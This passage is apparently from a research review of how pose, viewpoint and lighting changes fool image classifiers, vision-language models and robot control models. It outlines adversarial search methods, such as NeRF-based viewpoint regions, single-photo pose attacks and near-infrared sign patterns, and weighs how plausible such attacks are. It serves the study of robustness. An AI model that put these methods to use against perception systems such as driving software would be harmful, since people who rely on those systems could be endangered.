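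A third of the poses had bright light, a third medium and a third dim. For the median object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between its best and worst light. Alcorn and colleagues conclude that the light hardly matters, and none of the three levels made the network accurate. But 2.29 points is large next to an accuracy of 3.09%, which has little room to fall. The test also varied only the strength of a white overhead light, not its direction or colour, so it provides little evidence about the lighting attacks of Liu and colleagues.

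### Is 3% a fair figure?

The 3% figure covers a range of poses that few cameras would record. Alcorn and colleagues made every rotation angle equally likely, so the school bus was as likely to lie on its side or roof as to stand on its wheels. Only about 1.4% of random poses leave the bus within 15 degrees of upright in both pitch and roll, so a network that recognised every upright bus and no others would score about 1.4%.

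The object's distance from the camera also varied widely. In the matching set-up for the second renderer, it ranged from 2 to 30 units, so the object looked 15 times as wide at the nearest distance as at the farthest. Half of all random poses would put the object more than 16 units away, whereas the realism check had used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units.

Nearby objects were often cut off, because only the object's centre had to stay inside the picture. At the edge of the frame, about half of the object could be missing. If the bus fills half the picture's width and height, all of it is visible in only a quarter of random positions. Uniform sampling therefore produces few buses that are large and complete, and many that are tiny or cut off, some of which would be hard for a person to recognise too.

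The labels are also strict. The eight objects with less than 1% accuracy include a minibus, a minivan, a moving van and a police van, and mistaking one of these for another counts as an error.

Still, size and cropping can't be the main cause. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random procedure on three footballs, which look much the same from every side, and the network misclassified only 4% to 5% of the images. The footballs were distant or cut off just as often as the bus, although their black and white pattern may be easy to recognise from a fragment. The network misclassified 47% of the images of a volleyball and 48% of those of a table-tennis ball, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball". High-confidence errors on the main 30 objects were also spread fairly evenly across distances. Rotation probably accounts for most of the failures, and the 3% is best read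 as the share of all possible poses that the network recognises, not as its accuracy on a road.

### Small turns and other networks

Smaller changes than turning an object upside down can cause an error. Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object, changed one number in the pose at a time, trying 100 random values for each, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives the medians.

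| What changed | Share of random values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

A hundred random angles are about 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the search could easily have missed smaller harmful turns. But the starting poses came from the random sample, in which the recognisable poses form small, isolated regions, and many were probably already near the edge of one. So the table doesn't show that a bus seen from the front, at a normal distance, is usually eight degrees away from an error.

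Alcorn and colleagues tested whether poses that fool one ImageNet classifier also fool others. For each object, they picked 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and showed them to AlexNet and ResNet-50. For the median object, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of these poses and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects, so choosing poses that fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to its error rate. The overlap in wrong labels is more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7% of its errors, which would be very unlikely by chance with 1,000 labels.

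The test on the detector YOLOv3 has a better comparison. It used 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, but on only 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence. The two networks therefore seem to tend to fail on the same poses, although they were trained on different photographs for different tasks. The rate varied a lot by object. Of the 1,350 poses per object that had fooled Inception-v3, YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 4 and a pair of jeans in 943.

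Alcorn and colleagues suspected that the training photographs lacked the poses that caused errors. They searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same kind of object for the closest matches to some of these poses and found nothing similar. They also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found frames that fooled the network, so the problem isn't confined to renderings.

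### Searching for a region of bad viewpoints

Nobody can place a real camera exactly at a computed position, so finding a single viewpoint that causes an error isn't much use in practice. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for a region of viewpoints from which a network would fail.

They also wanted to attack real objects that have no mesh, so they represented each object with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on photographs of the object from many sides. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it, giving most weight to dense points with nothing dense in front of them.

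If v stands for the camera's six numbers, R(v) for the rendered picture and y for the correct label, the search looks for the probability distribution p that maximises

average over p of L(f(R(v)), y) + λ H(p)

L is the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p(v), which is larger when p is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the optimal p would put all its weight on the viewpoint with the highest loss. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favors a spread-out distribution.

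They used a bell curve for each of the six numbers, squeezed to keep every value within its permitted range. Doubling the width of one curve raises the entropy by about 0.69 (ignoring the squeezing), which makes up for a drop in loss of only 0.007 at their usual λ of 0.01. So the region grows only where the network's loss stays almost as high.

A NeRF is differentiable, but computing the gradient for one picture of 400 by 400 pixels would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Instead, each step of the search draws 50 viewpoints from the current distribution and weights each one's displacement from the centre by its loss, which moves the centre towards viewpoints with high losses. A similar rule adjusts the distribution's widths. Over 100 steps, the search renders 5,000 pictures.

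The main test used 100 synthetic objects. The camera started four units away and could move up to one unit along one axis and half a unit along the others. It could circle the object completely, but the other two angles had limits. The table shows the share of pictures each network got wrong.

| Viewpoint | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, within the permitted range | 54% | 48% |
| Drawn from the region, λ = 0 | 92% | 85% |
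| Drawn from the region, λ = 0.01 | 89% | 82% |
| Centre of the region, λ = 0 | 96% | 91% |
| Centre of the region, λ = 0.01 | 98% | 92% |
| Same centre, original 3D model, λ = 0 | 87% | 77% |
| Same centre, original 3D model, λ = 0.01 | 91% | 88% |

These error rates cover all the objects, including any that the network misnamed from ordinary viewpoints. The networks were wrong on about 20% of the pictures used to build the NeRFs. The random row is the fairer starting point, and it is far below the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues reported. The objects and networks differ, but the narrower range of distances and angles surely explains part of the gap.

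With λ at 0.01, the entropy term increased the typical spread in the angle around the object from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, as intended, while the error rate within the region fell only from 92% to 89%. A viewpoint found with the NeRF can fail to cause an error on the original model because the two renderings differ slightly. The last two rows show that the resulting drop in error rate was smaller with the entropy term, especially for ViT-B/16.

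Many of the errors don't require a 3D change in viewpoint. When Dong and colleagues allowed only changes equivalent to turning, shifting, scaling or cropping a flat picture, the search still found a view that caused an error for 85 of the 100 objects. With the angles limited to a quarter of their usual range and the camera's position fixed, it found one for 79.

### Filming real objects

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects 100 times each with a phone, built a NeRF of each and computed a viewpoint meant to fool ResNet-50. They then filmed each object from around that viewpoint and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame for a warplane, a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe, 99% of frames for a French loaf, 95% for a pineapple and 81% for a second warplane. It never misclassified the orange, which fits the footballs' results, since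 an orange also looks similar from every side.

Because the frames are so similar, the test effectively covers eight objects rather than 800 independent pictures. Dong and colleagues also don't report a comparison video filmed around an ordinary viewpoint. But they do show that the region of bad viewpoints is wide enough for a hand-held camera to hit, which was the purpose of the method. White paper under the objects simplified the background in these tests, but the researchers still found bad viewpoints without it for a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light.

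The method took about 11 hours per object on one graphics card. It also assumed that the difficult viewpoints lie in a single region, but a chair may be hard to recognise both from above and from below. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several and used a faster kind of NeRF, which cut the search from 8 hours to 3 minutes on the same card. It also compared both methods with random viewpoints on four networks.

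| Network | Random viewpoints | One region | Mixture of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79% | 96% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 92% | 92% |
| DeiT-B | 32% | 80% | 79% |
| Swin-B | 20% | 74% | 70% |

The last two networks, both transformers, fail much less often than the others from random viewpoints, but most of that difference disappears when a search is used to find viewpoints that cause errors. A low error rate on random views is therefore weak evidence that a network has no large blind spots.

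### ImageNet-V

Running the search for every network would have taken a lot of computation, so Dong and colleagues turned its results into a fixed test, ImageNet-V. It contains 10,000 pictures, 100 for each of their 100 objects, drawn from the regions that fooled ResNet-50. Of the 40 classifiers they tested, most were 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V.

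Transformers did best. Swin-L reached 47.40%, and ViT-H, a large transformer first trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, reached 49.85%. Larger networks generally beat smaller ones of the same family. Training against pixel attacks or on artificially distorted images didn't help much. None of these networks reached 50%, but in *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured 60% to 77% for four large models trained on images and captions from the web.

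A test built to fool ResNet-50 is likely to be hardest for networks that resemble it, which can distort the ranking by architecture. The 100,000 pictures in the follow-up test, ImageNet-V+, come from a search against ViT-B/16. When the search targeted each network separately, ViT-B/16 had 29% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 9%. On ImageNet-V+, ViT-B/16 scored only 12%, below ResNet-50's 16%. Swin-B, also a transformer, still beat both at 24%, so the advantage of transformers isn't just a result of how the pictures were selected.

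### Views from the training range

All these networks had learned from photographs taken by people, who rarely photograph a bus from underneath. The networks may fail only because such views are new to them. Madan and colleagues tested this as they had tested lighting, by searching for errors only within the range of viewpoints used in training.

The researchers rendered 40 models from each of 11 ShapeNet categories, about 1,000 times per model. They drew the camera's distance, direction, tilt, aim and angle of view from fixed ranges that allowed upside-down objects but kept the object in the frame, and they used the same ranges for the test images. Starting from new images that the network classified correctly, they ran their evolutionary search for nearby camera settings that caused an error. They averaged the results of ten runs, each with 20 starting images.

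| Network | Correct answers overturned by moving the camera | Average change, as a share of the permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71% | 1.83% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 58% | 1.79% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% |
| ViT | 85% | 1.34% |
| DeiT | 85% | 1.27% |
| DeiT, distilled | 86% | 1.22% |

Camera changes caused more errors than the same team's lighting changes, even though the average change was only about a third as large. Each coordinate of the camera's position could vary over 16 units. If the 1.83% average change is a share of that range, the camera moved by about 0.3 units. That would turn the view by roughly four degrees from four units away. Two networks designed to be insensitive to shifts of a flat image did better than the plain ResNet-18 but still failed about half the time.

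Unfamiliar views therefore can't explain all of the errors. They probably explain most of the 97% error rate that Alcorn and colleagues found, because ResNet-18 classified 70% of random views of new objects correctly after training on random views. (Its task was also easier, because it had only 11 labels to choose from and no object was cut off.) But even after this training, most of the views it classified correctly were very close to views it misclassified.

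However, a test view can be inside the training range and still be far from every training image. With ten camera numbers, 1,000 images are only enough to cover every combination of about two values per number. Even the images of all 440 models together cover fewer than four values per number. Most test views were of a familiar kind, but the network had probably never seen a similar object from almost the same position under similar light.

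Madan and colleagues prefer a geometric explanation. When inputs have many dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to the edge of their class, so a network that places the edge slightly wrong will make errors near almost every correct answer. For example, if a class fills a box, about a third of its points lie within 1% of the box's width from some side in 20 dimensions, and 87% do in 100 dimensions.

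They tested the idea on artificial data with two such boxes, using networks with more than 99% accuracy. The search found errors near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many training points, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points weren't enough.

The artificial data are good evidence that a highly accurate classifier can still make errors close to correct answers. Extending this to photographs is less certain. The image classifiers also made many errors on ordinary images, so special geometry isn't needed to explain an error close to a correct answer. Madan and colleagues also couldn't map the boundary between two kinds of object as they had for the boxes. They did try the search on ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a photograph would look if the camera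 moved slightly. The search found small movements that fooled a ResNet-18 and CLIP, but they show only examples and acknowledge that such images may fall outside the training distribution.

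## Do newer models still fail on unusual poses, and do people?

The best newer models fail much less often than older ones on random poses, but a search can still find poses that many of them misidentify. People name rotated objects almost perfectly when they have time to look, but after only a glimpse they do about as badly as many image classifiers. Most of the 2026 tests have models judge how far an object has turned rather than name it, so there is little direct evidence of how often current models misname objects in odd poses.

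### Thirty-eight networks and seventeen objects

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 image classifiers using Alcorn and colleagues' rendering method. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time and counted any pose more than ten degrees from the starting position as unusual. This includes some ordinary views, such as a jeep standing on its wheels but rotated about its vertical axis.

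Abbas and Deny report that accuracy fell by 29.5% on average, and by between 14.5% and 45.5% depending on the network. These figures appear to be percentage points, but the difference is small here because the networks started from high accuracy on upright objects.

The network with the smallest drop, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, had trained on 300 million images. Networks trained on more images generally did better, but SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, didn't beat Noisy Student. A smaller EfficientNet with the same training data and method only matched networks trained on far fewer images, so a network also seems to need enough parameters to benefit from the data. Noisy Student's training also included rotated and sheared copies of its images, which may have helped.

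Turning the objects about all three axes and also resizing them increased the drop in accuracy to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, this is about the drop expected if turning and resizing cause errors independently. For example, a network that is right on 90% of turned objects and 80% of resized ones would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of objects with both changes. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues, who varied rotation, distance and position together, found such low accuracy.

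Accuracy fell much less on real footage. On about 10,000 frames from videos that people took while walking around everyday objects, it was 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. However, the videos probably contain few very unusual views.

### People with two seconds, or a fraction of one

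Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would have avoided many of the networks' errors. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by showing people and networks the same 147 pictures of 3D models without backgrounds. The models covered 51 kinds of object. The object was upright in 51 pictures and rotated in the other 96, and EfficientNet-L2 had named the rotated object correctly in 51 pictures and incorrectly in 45.

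For each picture, the viewer chose between the correct name and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses, so random guessing would score 50%. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, to interrupt further processing of the image, and then the two names appeared. Everyone later repeated the test with no time limit and took two seconds per picture on average.

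| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Both Gemini models nearly matched people who had unlimited time, while GPT-4o fell well short and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than the average classifier. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because Ollikka and colleagues marked any answer that wasn't one of the two names as wrong.

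The choice of pictures lowered the networks' scores, because EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half of the rotated ones. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% on the rest. In Abbas and Deny's test, EfficientNet failed on only about 14.5% of unusual poses. Weighting the two groups to match that rate would raise the classifiers' average from 67% to about 76%. Even on the pictures that EfficientNet had got right, people did far better than the classifiers, scoring nearly 100%.

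### What does the extra time do?

Ollikka and colleagues infer that people need extra mental processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose, and that this processing takes time. An image classifier passes each picture through its layers once, so it can't spend longer on a hard one.

The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds supports this well, because only the exposure time and the group of viewers changed. The comparison with unlimited time supports it less well, because people could also read the two names while looking at the picture, and they had already seen it once. Someone who mistook a stretcher for something else could look again with the word "stretcher" in mind.

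The extra time has several possible explanations. The brain may need longer to gather enough visual information. Signals may instead have to travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which previous studies suggest begins after about 80 milliseconds. People may also need to move their eyes and draw on other brain regions, but these processes probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The experiment can't separate the first two explanations.

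People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the classifiers but made different mistakes. The classifiers' errors matched one another more than they matched people's. All five classifiers called the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right from a glimpse. People had more trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade's. From such examples, Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. This fits the pictures in the paper, but the study didn't vary structure and detail separately.

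### Worst-case poses from one photograph

Researchers can search for harmful poses to find out how badly a model can fail, rather than how often it fails on random ones. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this from a single photograph, without a mesh or pictures from other angles.

AdvDreamer is a program that cuts the object out of a photograph and fills the hole in the background. A network trained to guess 3D shape from one view reconstructs the object, including the sides not visible in the photograph. The program then turns, moves and resizes the object according to six numbers, and a diffusion model puts it back into the scene with suitable shadows.

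An evolutionary search adjusts the six numbers for 15 rounds. In each round it finds the ten candidates that most reduce the match between the picture and the correct name, then keeps the five that a network trained on 120,000 naturalness ratings rates as most natural. As in ViewFool, the result is a region of harmful poses. The table shows accuracy on 300 ImageNet photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Original | Random pose | Pose from the region | Centre of the region |
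|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 149 million | 98.0% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 18.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 94.4% | 61.7% | 50.9% | 15.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 2.5 billion | 96.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 18.7% |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 4.1 billion | 81.0% | 55.7% | 49.1% | 15.7% |

Making OpenCLIP 17 times as large barely changed its accuracy on random poses or on those found by search. Poses drawn from the region found by the search were also much less harmful than the pose at its centre. They lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by only about ten points more than random poses did, so the search mostly found narrow weak spots.

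As with the relit photographs, part of the drop may come from redrawing the object rather than turning it. It is also unclear how natural the pictures found by the search look, since they averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale for both realism and physical plausibility.

For each of 12 everyday objects, Ruan and colleagues searched for a pose that would cause errors, then filmed the real object in that pose. OpenCLIP named every object correctly in the ordinary photographs, none in the computer-generated pictures and 51.3% in the filmed frames. On multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 25.0% on the computer-generated pictures and 33.6% on the filmed frames. Turning a real object can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but the computer-generated pictures exaggerated the effect, especially for OpenCLIP. Filming the same objects in random poses would have shown how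 much of the drop came from searching for bad poses.

Ruan and colleagues also tested models that write captions and answer questions, including MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4o. On questions about photographs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random poses and 50.3% with the worst pose found. Random changes account for about three-quarters of the larger drop. The search used a CLIP encoder because it had no access to GPT-4o, so searching against GPT-4o directly might have lowered accuracy further. Moving or turning the object may also have changed the correct answer to some questions.

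### Robots and knocked-over cups

Two of the same researchers then searched for conditions that make robots fail. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up and placing an object.

The search could turn an important object to any orientation or, in separate runs, add a soft spot of light with adjustable position, width and brightness. It favoured settings that made the arm move differently from usual, with a large bonus if the task failed. The table gives average failure rates over four groups of tasks.

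| Model | Unchanged | Random rotation | Searched rotation | Random light | Searched light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88.0% | 12.5% | 34.5% |
| π0.5 | 4.0% | 35.0% | 86.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |

π0.5 resisted changes of light far better than OpenVLA, but rotation still defeated it. The search mattered a great deal in one group of tasks, where π0.5 failed 18% of the time with random rotations and 98% with searched ones. When Liu and colleagues sampled from a distribution ten times as wide as the one the search had found, the failure rate dropped back to 18%. A robot that copes with most random orientations can therefore still fail almost every time in a narrow range of them.

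However, the rotation figures don't clearly measure failures of vision. A robot arm that has learned to lift a cup by its rim may be unable to lift the same cup upside down, even if the model identifies its position and orientation correctly. Training on such cases reduced π0.5's failures, so at least some of the tasks were still possible. Testing a conventional controller that is given the object's exact position and orientation would show how many. The lighting results don't have this problem, because changing the lighting doesn't make a cup harder to grip.

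Liu and colleagues also show a real robot arm failing under both kinds of change. *GS-VLA* (2026) describes camera viewpoint as a major source of fragility in such models, whose success rates of 90% or more on LIBERO depended on keeping the cameras where they were during training.

### What the 2026 tests measure

Nobody seems to have repeated Ollikka and colleagues' naming test on 2026 models. The closest recent tests require models to reason about rotation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models on pictures of 73 products on a turntable, taken every five degrees. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score.

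| Question | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| What is the exact angle? (multiple choice) | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Guessing would score 33.3% on the second and third questions, so GPT-5.4 could detect that an object had turned but was poor at estimating how far. People also struggled with exact angles, but they typically confused neighbouring ones, such as 30 and 45 degrees. Wang and colleagues closely examined three smaller models, which chose 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time and did the same when they received no pictures.

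A simple classifier trained on the smaller models' internal signals told small, medium and large turns apart better than the models themselves did. The weakness is therefore partly in how these models use the information they have encoded.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that vision-language models could recognise the result of a 180-degree rotation when shown it, but often couldn't predict it from the original picture. Naming an object in an odd pose is a different ability from predicting how it would look in another pose, and prediction seems to be harder for these models. None of these results shows that GPT-5.4 would misname a rotated mug.

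*MentisOculi* (2026) tests models and people on puzzles that require mental imagery. Gemini 3 solved about the same share of puzzles as people had solved after five to ten seconds. People spent longer on harder puzzles, but Gemini 3 wrote no more reasoning text for the hardest level than for the level two below it. A model that can reason for longer doesn't necessarily do so when a visual problem requires it.

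A network trained on several pictures of each scene has matched people at recognising shapes from new viewpoints. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, which had learned to predict depth and camera positions from such pictures. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick out the different object. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. DINOv2, the image network that supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5.

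VGGT had no training on this task, so learning from several views of a scene probably accounts for much of its advantage over DINOv2. Its internal processing also predicted people's reaction times. But the task is to match shapes, which a network could do perfectly without being able to recognize either object as a mug.

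## Are changes of shape and light more plausible than changes of texture?

Only some changes of shape and light are more plausible than changes of texture. Awkward poses and low sun occur every day, so an error they cause is more plausible than one that needs a specially painted object. A pattern of tiny dents, however, is no more likely than a painted pattern to arise by chance, and it is harder to make.

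"Plausible" can mean that a change happens without an attacker, that an attacker could produce it, or that an onlooker would find nothing odd about it. A change can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, buses sometimes overturn by accident, but an onlooker would find an overturned bus odd. A mug with dents a tenth of a millimetre deep looks normal, but a potter would struggle to reproduce those exact dents. The table applies the three tests to each kind of harmful change.

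| What changes | Happens without an attacker? | Could an attacker produce it? | Does it look ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and viewpoint | Often | Yes, for anything movable | Usually |
| Sun and sky | Often | Only by waiting | Yes |
| Lamps and projectors | Sometimes | Yes, indoors or at night | Depends on the pattern |
| Vertices, by centimetres | Occasionally | Yes, with a large 3D printer | Like a damaged object |
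| Vertices, by fractions of a millimetre | Very rarely | With difficulty | Yes |
| Normals, each pixel separately | No | No | No such object exists |
| Gloss and roughness | Probably, but hardly tested | Crudely | Usually |
| Texture | Rarely | Yes, by printing | Often not |

### More plausible than what?

Zeng and colleagues suspected that scene changes are more physically plausible than pixel changes and therefore a more serious security concern. Liu and colleagues made a similar case in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*. Both mainly compared scene changes with pixel attacks, which are easy to beat on plausibility. To change pixels directly, an attacker has to hack into the camera system, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) points out. An attacker with a printer can avoid that problem by altering an object's texture instead.

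Xiao and colleagues compared shape with texture more directly. They argued that a painted pattern on an otherwise plain object may attract attention, and that shape and texture are easier to manipulate in practice than light.

Their own results don't support the point about attention, because they describe the colour changes in their texture attacks on plain objects as barely noticeable. But an ordinary printer might not reproduce such faint differences, and a camera might not record them. A pattern that has to work when printed, at a distance and in changing light usually needs much more contrast, so the argument is more convincing for real objects than for the rendered ones in their experiments.

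The answer also depends on the object. A bold pattern looks strange on a white mug but normal on a shirt. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes one set of adversarial camouflage clothes as natural-looking.

### Who would need a small change?

Gilmer and colleagues asked what real attackers would be free to do. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the attacker's side. Someone on a list of banned visitors can wear any disguise that a guard would take for a real face. A spammer can design a picture from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show it anything.

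They also looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack with an altered input nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Many attackers would benefit from a less visible change, since it gives them deniability and may take longer to discover, but they could use a visible change if the invisible one failed.

Their best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers had designed stickers that make a network misread one, but an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Knocking it over is a change of pose that requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any viewpoint and against any network.

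This argument applies to tiny dents as much as to pixel noise. Someone who wants a car to fail to detect a traffic cone can remove the cone, which is much easier than printing a new one with carefully placed dents. Gilmer and colleagues add that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

The argument is weaker when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. A car's designers can plan for a missing sign, for example by storing its position on a map, but a speed limit that the car misreads with high confidence may be harder to catch. Passing drivers can also easily see that a sign has fallen, so someone will probably report it, whereas a subtly altered sign could stay up for months.

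There is little sign that real attackers use computed changes of any kind. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. In some, academics had attacked realistic or even working systems without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that anyone had ever used gradients to get past a detector.

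If deliberate attacks are rare, the most important test is whether a harmful change occurs without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network will get an ordinary input wrong. The more often a network fails on ordinary scenes, the more often this attack succeeds.

### Poses, sunlight and lamps

Changes of pose meet that test best. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 misclassified about half of random views, before any search for adversarial ones. Some of those views are rare, such as a chair seen from directly above, but fallen bicycles and vans parked across the road are common. An attacker can also turn an object by hand, without a printer or a projector. The main restriction is that someone outside a car can't choose where its camera is.

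Sunlight also changes naturally, and Liu and colleagues found some skies that cause errors, though it isn't clear how rare those skies are. Xiao and colleagues are right that an attacker can't control such light. That is a reason to doubt lighting as a method of attack, but a self-driving car still has to recognize signs in natural light, including at sunset.

Attackers have more control over lamps. Indoors, even careless lighting can cause failures, since random spotlights caused most of those in Watanabe and colleagues' simulated robot tests. Outdoors, daylight overwhelms most visible projections. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses near-infrared light to put patterns on traffic signs instead. People can't see this light, so a camera that records it may pick up a pattern that passers-by miss. The attack still has to line the pattern up with the sign,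 and its search allows for motion blur, changes in distance and brightness, and alignment errors of up to five pixels in each direction. The pattern works like an invisible sticker, so this is effectively a texture attack made with light.

### Dents of different sizes

Whether a dent is plausible depends mostly on its size. On a mug, Liu and colleagues let each vertex move at most a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Many 3D printers build objects in layers about that thick, so the ridges they leave would be about as large as the dents. On a clay mug, the glaze might fill in the dents.

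Dents are also very unlikely to form the right pattern by chance. Suppose the mug's mesh has 10,000 vertices, half of them facing the camera, and that only movement in or out matters. The attacker then has 5,000 useful numbers to adjust. By the same estimate as for random lighting, random dents would have only about 1/√5,000, or a seventieth, of the effect of the most harmful ones. The same is true of a painted pattern with one shade per vertex, so tiny dents do no better than paint on this test, although they have the advantage that nobody notices them.

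Dents of a few centimetres are much easier to make. Cao and colleagues' dented objects fooled driving software in small physical tests. Random dents occasionally worked in simulation, so ordinary damage might too. It is also easier to imagine why someone would make large changes of shape. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder who had to pass both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic mask to printed glasses that fool only the camera.

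### Normals that fit no surface

An attack on surface normals can fail all three tests because the altered object may be impossible. Xiao and colleagues raised this objection to Zeng and colleagues' attack, which changes the normal at each pixel separately.

Let z be the height of a surface above the picture at each point (x, y), and write p and q for its slopes in the two directions:

p = ∂z/∂x and q = ∂z/∂y

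The normal points along (−p, −q, 1), so choosing a normal is the same as choosing two slopes. On a smooth surface the slopes must satisfy

∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x

Under this condition, the height of a point can't depend on the route taken to it. Suppose four neighbouring points form the corners of a square. Starting from the bottom left corner, the slopes climb one unit along the bottom edge and stay level up the right-hand side, but they stay level up the left-hand side and climb two units along the top. The top right corner is then one unit high by the first route and two by the second, so no surface can have these slopes. A normal map has two free numbers per pixel and a surface has only one height per pixel, so about half of the attacker's freedom is physically meaningless.

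A real surface might still produce a similar picture. If a white lamp shines from the left, a small change in brightness depends mainly on the slope from left to right. An attacker could go along each row of pixels and choose heights that give the desired brightness. Neighbouring rows might then end up at quite different heights, which would make the surface jagged. The picture would also change under a different light. Zeng and colleagues don't report trying to turn an attacked normal map into a surface. Until someone does, their success rate of nearly 90% shows that networks are sensitive to fine shading, but not that anyone could build the objects.

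The relief would also be very shallow. If a ten-centimetre mug fills half the width of a 448-pixel image, each pixel covers about 0.45 millimetres. Tilting the surface by one degree across one pixel then changes its height by less than 0.01 millimetres.

### Gloss

An object's material properties often change naturally, as when rain makes a road sign shinier or dust makes it duller. Almost nobody has measured how often such changes fool a network.

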